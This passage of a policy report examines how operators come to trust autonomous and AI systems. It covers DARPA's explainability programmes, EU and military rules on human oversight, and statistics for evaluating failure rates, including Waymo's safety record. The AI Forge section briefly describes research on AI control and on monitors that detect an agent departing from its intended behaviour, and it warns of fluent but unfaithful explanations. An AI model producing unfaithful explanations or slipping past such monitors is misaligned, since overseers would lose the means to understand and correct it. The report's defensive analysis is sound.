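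The finding about errors is the most encouraging for appropriate trust, because explanations are most useful when they expose mistakes people would otherwise have accepted. The evidence is limited, though, because Turek gives no effect sizes for these lessons and about 10,800 of the participants did the experiments unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. These participants had far less at stake than an intelligence analyst or a drone operator, and most had far less training.

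In one study that did involve experts, researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare used instructive examples from an algorithm's training images to show radiologists how it detected pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. By the programme's standards this was a success, because they had learned how the algorithm behaved. But a radiologist who can predict the algorithm's answer still has to decide whether it is correct.

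The trade-off between performance and explainability was also less strict than DARPA had expected. Researchers had developed algorithms to show which parts of an image a classifier relied on. The Berkeley team used them to check whether the classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence as in training, and to correct its answer if necessary. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These are modest gains on a few image collections, and the programme's managers did not claim that explainable systems always perform better.

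The managers also acknowledged what had not worked. They had asked the psychology team for a computational model of explanation, meaning a program that would predict how an explanation affects a user. This proved too ambitious, and the team produced descriptive models instead. The managers had also planned for every team to tackle one of two common problems in the second phase, but they dropped this in favour of a wide range of problems. They learned more about where explanations might be useful, but the variety made it hard to compare one team's method with another's.

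The Oregon State team compared four combinations of explanations for an agent's actions, and none was clearly best. The researchers came to suspect that users struggle to form a coherent picture of an AI partly because the AI has no coherent model of its own, and they then built an agent that had one. If they are right, better explanations of the existing agent would have been of limited use.

The managers concluded in 2021 that different people need different explanations, and that the field still lacked well-established ways to measure whether an explanation works. The Naval Research Laboratory had ended up scoring how well the teams designed their experiments, because a badly designed study could make a useless explanation look effective. Researchers have since run many more experiments to test whether explanations help people rely on systems appropriately, with mixed results.

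### Assurance and the British programme

While DARPA had concentrated on explanation, the Assured Autonomy workshops, supported by a US National Science Foundation (NSF) grant, focused more on evaluation. Researchers met in October 2019 to discuss the problems and in February 2020 to discuss existing methods, then held a third event to review their draft conclusions.

Topcu and colleagues report that an argument for a system's fitness, such as an assurance case, is valid only in its intended context. For example, certifying a delivery robot for dry pavements does not show that it can handle ice. The developer should therefore state which conditions the argument covers and how sensitive it is to changes in them, and ideally update it as conditions change.

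The workshops produced an agenda but no experimental results. The participants wanted a network of research institutes on autonomy, and complained that the country had no national research programme on assurance. They also warned that a very strict requirement might keep the public safe today but stifle innovation, while a weak one would expose people to the risks straight away.

Britain funded a national programme through UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funder, which put £33 million into Trustworthy Autonomous Systems. Its coordinating hub, at the universities of Southampton and Nottingham and King's College London, aimed to enable systems that are "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice" by individuals, society and government. A project can achieve either of these goals without the other. In 2003, for example, crews trusted the Patriot missile system, at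 least judging by the Army's training, but that trust was not justified.

The hub produced a review of military uses, *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (Krause, 2021). Krause found that trust in autonomous systems among the armed forces was underdeveloped, and that closing these "trust gaps" would take long-term engagement. Krause also quotes a senior US Navy commander who was worried about too much trust, and admits that there was too little research to give a clear picture.

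Krause takes a more useful distinction from work by Bradshaw and colleagues in 2013. A system's self-sufficiency is how much it can do without help, and its self-directedness is how much freedom it has to make its own decisions. Giving a limited system too much freedom invites overtrust, while giving a very capable system too little leads people to under-rely on it and miss opportunities to use it well. So a commander who can't easily change what her operators think of a machine may still be able to change what it is allowed to do. For example, she could let a drone choose its own route but require a person to approve each landing site until tests show that it chooses them safely.

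### From the AI Action Plan to AI Forge

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a national strategy that called for a DARPA-led development programme on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. The result is AI Forge, which DARPA and the NSF developed with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST.

DARPA launched the public phase on June 1, 2026. Its announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), explains that private industry has neglected many problems important to national security because solving them brings no immediate profit. At a January workshop, DARPA had agreed on a list of problems with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies.

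One of the five interpretability challenges in DARPA's *AI Forge* guide for university research teams is to find the causes of a model's behaviour. Many current methods show only that an input feature correlated with a decision, and that correlation may not hold under stress. DARPA wants methods that identify which internal mechanism caused a decision, so that an operator can predict what the model will do in new conditions and test the prediction.

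Failures that develop slowly are another challenge. An AI system may fail only after a long series of interactions, because of something that happened near the beginning. Investigators, who may not have access to the system's internals, would need a reliable record of the interactions and a way to test which event caused the failure. This is the accountability problem from the Assured Autonomy workshops, but the length of the record makes it harder.

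DARPA also wants explanations of software agents that set goals, make plans, use tools and store memories. The guide describes a shift from explaining why a model produced a particular word to explaining why a system took a whole sequence of actions. When a monitor detects that an agent has departed from its intended behaviour, the tools should suggest possible causes for people to test. The guide also covers scientific discovery, where it is difficult for people to evaluate the results of an AI system whose expertise has surpassed their own.

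The remaining challenge is to produce explanations automatically, since specialists cannot analyse every model by hand. DARPA warns that automation may create "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and so lead to dangerous overtrust. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the behaviour. For example, a drone might turn back because a shadow on the ground resembles one in its training data. Given only the flight log, a language model might generate the explanation that the drone turned back to avoid worsening weather. The operator finds this reasonable and sends the drone out again on a sunny afternoon, when there are more shadows. She would have been better off without an explanation, because she would have known that she did not understand the drone's behaviour. DARPA proposes verifying explanations continuously so that they do not become a new source of error.

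This view is more skeptical of explanation than DARPA's was in 2017, which is an improvement. But the agenda may have gone backwards on testing with operators. The guide calls for rigorous benchmarks relevant to military missions, but none of its five interpretability challenges explicitly includes experiments with operators, which XAI treated as indispensable. Projects also last only 12 months, which leaves less time for such experiments. The XAI teams began work in May 2017 and did not have their first formal evaluations until the autumn of 2018.

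It is too early to judge the programme's results. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page on the platform that handles the programme's submissions, describes a competition in which universities send in short proposals and the best teams pitch theirs in person. First-round budgets were capped at $1.5 million per project. In August 2026 the page listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

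DARPA is also funding a different approach through CLARA, a programme launched in February 2026 that combines machine learning with automated reasoning (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). The reasoning component produces logical proofs that people can check. CLARA would build explainability into the system from the start, much as XAI's interpretable models were meant to do, reducing the need to reconstruct the reasons afterwards.

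### Raising trust and matching it

These agendas use the word "trust" in ways that are easy to confuse. XAI aimed at appropriate trust, and its main measure of trust counted a user's refusal to rely on a bad recommendation as a success. Yet some of its teams described their aim as "engendering trust" or improving it. The Pentagon's 2022 Responsible AI pathway has a tenet called "warfighter trust", which could mean either more trust or trust that fits the system. DARPA's *AI Forge* web page states the hypothesis that research on interpretability, control and robustness can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. Faster adoption is good if the research improves the systems or shows that they already work, but it leaves operators worse off if it results from a convincing, false explanation.

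The worked example from the previous section can quantify the difference. The system fails in 2% of ordinary situations and 30% of hard ones. Stepping in carries a penalty of 1, and a failure that nobody prevents carries a penalty of 20. Suppose an operator partly trusts the system and leaves it half of each kind of situation. One agency persuades her to leave it 90% of both kinds. Another teaches her to tell the two kinds apart, so she leaves it 90% of the ordinary situations but only 10% of the hard ones.

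| What the operator leaves to the system | Total cost, 100 hard situations in 1,000 | Total cost, 150 hard situations in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of everything | 980 | 1,120 |
| 90% of everything | 964 | 1,216 |
| 90% of ordinary, 10% of hard situations | 564 | 616 |

With 100 hard situations, the campaign to raise trust nearly doubles her use of the system but saves almost nothing. With 150, it makes her worse off. Raising trust in all situations helps only if the average failure rate is below 5%, the threshold for stepping in. The modest increase from 100 to 150 hard situations raises that rate from 4.8% to 6.2%. A war might well contain more hard situations than the exercises in which the crew learned to trust the machine.

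If an agency judged the two campaigns by how much operators used the system, it would still choose the wrong one. The operator who learned to tell the situations apart leaves 82% of them to the system in the first case and 78% in the second, and by that measure both look worse than 90%.

Surveys of trust can mislead in the same way. Krause reports considerable public opposition in Britain and the United States to lethal autonomous systems, but notes that this opposition falls significantly when questions give some context and are not framed in terms of life or death. A ministry that wanted only acceptance could therefore gain some by describing the same machines differently.

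Higher trust can be the right result. Turek reports that users' trust in a self-driving system rose significantly more when they could give it advice in the form of written rules than it did with explanations alone. That increase alone doesn't show whether the users became better or worse at judging the car. But the advice also made the car safer by supplying knowledge that the learning algorithm had missed, so at least some of the extra trust was probably deserved. To find out how much, the researchers would have to compare the rise in trust with the rise in safety in each situation. The Pentagon has since set up a centre to measure calibrated trust, which suggests that at least part of the department wants to know more than whether trust has increased.

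## What do laws and military rules require?

Laws and military rules, unlike research programmes, can require people to build systems that their users can judge. These rules cover different people, and some of the strictest duties do not apply yet. The European Union has two relevant laws, the AI Act of 2024 and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data. The Pentagon has Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, and Britain's Ministry of Defence has JSP 936 on AI. NIST, the US standards agency, has published four voluntary principles of explainable AI.

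| Rule | Who must comply | What they must do | Who gets the information | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | State tested accuracy and known limits, and make output interpretable | Organisations that use the systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The same providers | Design systems that people can oversee effectively | The overseers | Same dates |
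| AI Act, Article 86 | Organisations that use the systems | Explain the system's role in a decision | The person affected | Start date passed in August 2026, effect uncertain |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Organisations that make automated decisions about people | Explain the logic involved | The person affected | Has applied since 2018 |
| Directive 3000.09 | The US Department of Defense | Test weapons realistically and make them understandable | Commanders and operators | Issued in 2012, revised in 2023 |
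| JSP 936 | The British Ministry of Defence | Assess AI systems throughout their lives and train staff | Operators and other staff | Published in 2024 |
| NIST's four principles | Nobody | Give accurate, understandable explanations and signal limits | Users | Voluntary, published in 2021 |

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties concern systems it classifies as high-risk. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites the European Commission's estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market fall into this category. A system can qualify under either of two annexes. Annex I covers AI used in product safety, such as a safety component of a medical device. Annex III covers eight areas of use, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*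 by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The Act divides responsibility between providers, which develop systems and market them under their own names, and deployers, which use them. If a firm buys software to rank job applicants, the software company is the provider and the firm is the deployer.

Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022), in *Legal Provocations for HCI*, observed that the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act treated trustworthiness as essentially a matter of managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Articles 13 and 14 are the main provisions that bear on what users believe about a system.

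Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state how accurate the system was in testing and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy.

The second requirement matters more, since the user in the earlier worked example roughly halved her losses once she knew which situations were hard. Article 13 requires the provider to name the hard situations it knows about, but does not expressly require a separate failure rate for each. A provider that does little testing will also know of few hard situations to name.

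The Act is vaguer about explaining individual outputs. The instructions must describe the system's ability to supply information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

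Laux and Ruschemeier believe the EU AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Article 14 warns about over-reliance on a system's output, but it does not mention the opposite error of habitually overriding a good system, which also does harm. Article 13 aims for deployers to use output "appropriately," which is broad enough to include both errors.

Laux and Ruschemeier's main complaint is that the duty falls on the wrong party. Only the provider has to enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias depends partly on motivation and on how an organisation arranges its work, which the deployer controls. A software company that puts a warning on the screen still can't reduce the number of applications a recruiter has to review in an hour. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

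Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as finding a suspect's face in camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If each checker wrongly accepts one false match in five and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one in 25. But if both defer to the machine for the same reason, the second check adds much less, and in the worst case nothing. The requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and those are some of the most likely uses.

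### When the duties begin, and what they leave out

Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I from 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes Annex III systems as stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. According to the regulation's preamble, the articles were postponed because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

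A high-risk system that a private company has in service before the relevant date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

The Omnibus also weakened a more general duty, which required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of that literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual, according to the amended article in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under Article 26, people who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent.

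The Act's articles on oversight will have little direct effect on most of the machines in this report. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*, which gives the law's scope, excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts products under the laws in Section B of Annex I from nearly all of the Act, including Articles 13 and 14. Section B includes the laws on cars, trains and civil aircraft, and the Omnibus has moved machinery there too, which affects many industrial robots. The laws for each sector are eventually meant to contain equivalent requirements. For machinery, the Commission must write them in time for August 2028. For aviation, it must take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when it makes rules on AI safety components. A driver in Europe whose car's cameras are facing low sun therefore has to rely on vehicle regulations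 rather than Article 14.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

Articles 13 and 14 serve people who use a system, whereas data protection law serves people it makes decisions about, such as loan applicants. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, an organisation that makes a purely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects must give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved". Recital 71, in the law's preamble, goes further and mentions an explanation of the decision reached, but recitals help courts interpret a law and do not create rights of their own.

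In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued that the binding text guaranteed at most an explanation of how a system works in general, not an explanation of a particular decision. A bank can give the general explanation before anyone applies, for example by announcing that it considers income, debts and payment history. Only an explanation of the decision tells an applicant why the bank turned her down. As evidence, they pointed out that the European Parliament had proposed a binding right to an explanation of the decision, but that in the final law this right appeared only in the recital.

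Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining how a system works can be neatly separated from explaining a particular result. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, a full enough account of how it works also shows why it reached that result.

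In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's credit inadequate. Under the ruling, the organisation must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome.

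This ruling goes against Wachter and colleagues on the central point, because an account that an organisation could have written before the customer applied would not be enough. Because the Court's test includes the word "actually", a plausible account of reasons the system did not use would also fail. The ruling does not settle how to explain a neural network. "Had your income been €300 a month higher, you would have passed" is easy to understand and gives an applicant something to dispute, but it does not show how often the system misjudges people like her. A company cannot refuse to explain a decision simply by citing trade secrets. It must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

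Article 15's duty to explain the logic applies to solely automated decisions, which gives organisations a reason to add a token human reviewer. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that token review does not count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even though someone at the lender makes the formal decision.

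Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions in which a person plays a part. When a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, anyone significantly affected in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for an explanation. The deployer must then clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article covers most kinds of Annex III system and applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

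It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 today. The Omnibus postponed parts of Chapter III of the Act, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* still gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. However, the right applies only if the system is high-risk, and the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. A deployer could argue that no system qualifies until then, and an applicant could reply that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to.

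The Omnibus also allows a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, to order companies it supervises to explain their AI systems.

### Military rules

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* still listed it among the department's rules in September 2025. The directive covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and some that are less autonomous. It excludes unarmed platforms, such as drones that only take photographs.

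The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Weapons must go through rigorous hardware and software checks, then realistic testing. The tests should establish that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must also complete engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. If engineers change the weapon after initial operational testing, testers must check it again.

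The weapon's interface must also be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Training must cover what the weapon can and cannot do in realistic conditions. The requirement to show status is directly relevant to the 2003 F-18 shootdown, which involved confusion over Patriot's mode, though even with a clear display an officer still has to look at it or ask someone who has.

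The 2023 version also asks for technologies that are transparent to, auditable by and explainable by "relevant personnel", who need not be the operators. A weapon might satisfy this wording if an engineer can explain its behaviour in a laboratory, even if that doesn't help the crew.

Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the review. Patriot in automatic mode would probably be exempt in at least some uses, but it would still have to meet the testing and design requirements. The Pentagon can change all of these rules without legislation because they are set by a directive, which is an internal order.

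Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, came out in November 2024 and covers AI throughout the Ministry of Defence, including systems that are not weapons. According to *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, a training aid made with the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, JSP 936 requires staff who work with AI to have suitable qualifications and experience. Systems must be designed so that operators can understand and predict what they do, and the ministry must assess each system throughout its life.

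The training aid links these demands to a 2018 paper by Roff and Danks, *"Trust but Verify"*, which distinguishes trust based on a system's predictable behaviour, which suits simple tools, from trust based on understanding its values, beliefs and dispositions. Roff and Danks argue that people need the second kind for weapons that adapt to changing circumstances, and that armed forces' buying and training practices make it hard to develop. Bryson, who holds that trust is a relationship between peers, would presumably object to the word "trust". Even so, an adaptive weapon's past behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do in untested conditions, so operators also need some idea of how it chooses.

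### A system that signals its limits

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by NIST, is not binding. Its first principle is that a system should supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. The second is that the intended audience should be able to understand these explanations, and the third is that the explanations should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. An explanation can meet the second principle but not the third, as in DARPA's example of a fluent but unfaithful narrative.

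The fourth principle, knowledge limits, is the most directly relevant to appropriate trust. A system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output. NIST gives the example of a program that identifies bird species. If the program is given a picture of an apple, it should report that it found no bird. It also should not name a species when the picture is too blurred.

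The driver in low sun can learn from the manual that glare impairs the cameras, but she needs a signal from the car to know when it is happening. The drivers in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed got no such signal in time. Articles 13 and 14 do not expressly require one, although a provider might use one to help overseers notice anomalies. The directive comes closer to requiring one, since it calls for a weapon to seek operator input or break off the engagement.

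It is hard to build a system that reliably signals its own limits, because a learned policy can have high confidence in a wrong decision, especially in situations unlike its training data. Setting the system to warn at even slight uncertainty doesn't solve this, because it brings back the problem of false alarms.

### When oversight is only nominal

Critics doubt these rules' assumption that a person with the right information, training and controls can oversee a machine. Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, argues that empirical evidence does not support requirements for human oversight, and that restricting only "solely" automated decisions gives people only superficial protection. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises this criticism and adds Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone": a human overseer with little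 control may absorb the blame when the machine fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that human review in US government agencies could become "procedural theater". Spatola's own research found that people came to rely more on AI systems that gave them direct answers than on ones that supported their deliberation. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made people worse at spotting even obvious errors. Under time pressure and productivity targets, an official may also find that questioning the system does her more harm than good.

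The earlier decision rule shows why she may be acting reasonably from her own point of view. Her threshold for stepping in is $I/F$, where $F$ is the harm from a failure. For society, $F$ includes the harm to an applicant who wrongly loses a benefit. The official may bear almost none of that harm, but she bears all the consequences of missing her target. Her private threshold could therefore be far too high even if she knows exactly how reliable the system is, and then more information about the system would not help.

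Companies can also treat oversight as paperwork. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams asked about Article 26 point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. The economist Johannes Walter complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

Defenders of the AI Act can argue that it does not assume human oversight solves every problem. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". A company therefore cannot escape the rules by adding a reviewer. *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the Commission's draft guidelines treat oversight as one of the conditions a high-risk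 system must meet. Article 14 aims oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, including those on accuracy. It also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which a company cannot demonstrate with an organisational chart.

This is a good answer to the charge that the law relies on human review alone, but a weaker one to the charge that the review will be nominal, because somebody has to enforce the word "effectively". Laux and Ruschemeier point out that it is hard to prove automation bias affected a decision, since for many decisions nobody can say what the outcome would have been without it. They propose that the technical standards under the Act should refer to the latest research on automation bias. Spatola wants agencies to test whether users can still detect failures after long exposure to a system, and to monitor over-reliance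 once the system is in use.

A test of this kind is feasible where the right answer is known. If a deployer mixes 100 false face matches into a reviewer's normal workload and she rejects 20, her true detection rate is probably between about 13% and 29%, which the deployer could hardly call effective oversight. The same method would not work for judging which applicant most deserves a job, so the difficulty Laux and Ruschemeier raise remains for such decisions.

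A crew facing a ballistic missile may have only seconds, so it often cannot review each engagement carefully. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States argued that human judgment over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander can exercise judgment beforehand, when she decides where, when and against which targets to activate it. This spares the operator an impossible last-minute review, but it makes the commander depend heavily on testing. If the tests did not include the conditions her unit will meet, she has little basis for judgment and may have no time to correct a mistake.

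## How is a learned policy evaluated, and why is an average score not enough?

The evaluation of a learned policy usually starts with a score. In reinforcement learning, the score comes from rewards, which are numbers that designers attach to outcomes. A delivery robot might earn 10 for reaching the customer and lose 1,000 for hitting someone. The return of a single run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted:

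$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. A policy's value, $V^{\pi}(s)$, is its expected return from state $s$.

Discounting makes an agent prefer earlier rewards, and it keeps the sum finite in tasks with no fixed end. It can also understate the danger of later events. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the robot makes ten decisions a second, a collision 50 seconds into the run counts for only $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, of its full penalty, so the loss of 1,000 shrinks to about 7. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, note that many researchers train agents on discounted return but evaluate them on the average return per episode, which is one complete run of the task. This counts the penalty in full, but the result is still an average.

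### Scoring a policy from runs or from old records

The most direct way to estimate a policy's value is to run it many times and average the returns. If the robot earns 10 when it arrives and 0 when it doesn't, and it arrives nine times out of ten, the policy's value is 9. The average of 100 runs will usually fall within 0.6 of that, and halving this margin takes four times as many runs.

Testing a policy on a real machine is slow and expensive, and a bad policy can do damage during the test. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues add that many real systems have no good simulator, and that owners usually expect a minimum level of performance before they let a new policy control anything. But owners often have records of the old controller, which may be a person or another program. Off-policy evaluation uses one policy's records to estimate how another would perform.

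The simplest method is importance sampling. It multiplies each recorded reward by a weight, which is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action divided by the probability that the old policy would:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}$$

For example, suppose a car that meets an obstacle can either brake, which earns 10, or steer, which earns 0. The old policy chose each action half the time, and the new one brakes with probability 0.9.

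| Recorded action | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Reward | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 10 | 18 |
| Steer | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Half the records contribute 18 and half contribute 0, so the estimate is 9. This is correct, because the new policy would earn $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 9$. Getting the estimate didn't require running the new policy. The plain average of the records is 5, which is the value of the old policy.

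The estimate is less precise than one from real runs because the weighted rewards, 18 and 0, are more spread out than the rewards the new policy would earn. In this case, it takes nine records to match the precision of one run. The method also fails if the old policy never took an action that the new one takes. For example, if the old policy always braked, its records can't show what happens when the car steers, however many there are.

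In longer tasks the weights multiply, and the estimate soon becomes unstable. Suppose the car meets 20 obstacles. A record in which it brakes every time has a weight of $1.8^{20}$, about 127,000. The new policy would produce such a run about 12% of the time, but the old one does so only about once in a million runs. A far more typical record, with ten brakes and ten steers, has a weight of about 0.00004. A set of 10,000 records would almost certainly include no all-braking run, and the estimate would depend on a few records with unusually large weights. A different set of 10,000 could give a very different estimate. By a common rule of thumb, 20,000 of these records provide about as much information as one run of the new policy, and a real drive involves far more than 20 decisions.

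In one alternative, the direct method, researchers use the records to learn a model of how the environment responds to actions, then run the new policy inside the model. Another, doubly robust estimation, starts with the model's prediction and corrects it with weighted records. Both depend on the records, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that safety violations will probably be very rare in them. An owner may therefore get a decent estimate of how often a new policy finishes the job but learn almost nothing about how often it hurts people.

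### How many trials a rare failure takes

Suppose a system fails with probability $r$ on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without failing is $(1-r)^n$. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below $r$ needs a clean record so long that a system with rate $r$ would have had only a 5% chance of achieving it:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad n \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

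Showing that a failure rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure. Showing that it is below one in 100,000, the threshold in the earlier example of a catastrophic failure, takes about 300,000. If one trial fails, the number of trials required rises from $3/r$ to about $4.7/r$.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. They used a US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To demonstrate a rate that low, cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article on the report. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. Paddock told GlobalSpec that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles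 at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not supply enough evidence, and that some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, roughly the distance in that example. The national death rate for 2025 was 1.10 per 100 million miles, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). At that rate, the example's distance would be about 273 million miles.

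But Waymo's miles do not meet the test, because they were not free of deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was fatally hit by another car, according to the newspaper report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the calculation counts every death, and one death raises the target to about 430 million miles. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis, since it includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in deaths, and it does not report deaths separately.

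Less severe harm is more common, so it takes fewer miles to measure. RAND reported 78 injuries and 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles in 2015, so reaching a given level of confidence about injuries takes about one-seventieth of the distance needed for deaths. Waymo calculates that its cars had three crashes involving serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. That is a 95% reduction. Even if three was a lucky result and the long-run average is nine, the reduction is still about 85%. Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone.

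Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so they think the comparison mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses this objection. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims even against people driving recent models. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary driver on the streets where Waymo operates has good reason to trust the Waymo.

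### What the average hides

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and described the study in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It counted crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's figures run to June 2026, and those in the table count crashes in which anyone was injured.

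| City | Reportable crashes compared with human drivers (IIHS) | Injury crashes compared with human drivers (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |
| All cities covered | 68% lower | 82% lower |

The Austin figure in the IIHS column comes from a small sample and may mean little. San Francisco's results are harder to dismiss. Of the three cities with the most driving, it has the smallest improvement by one measure and the largest by the other. The two columns count different kinds of crash and cover different years, and Waymo also weights its human benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It isn't clear how much each of these contributes to the discrepancy. Someone in San Francisco who reads only the bottom row would not know that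 her city's result depends so much on whether she is concerned about injuries or vehicle damage.

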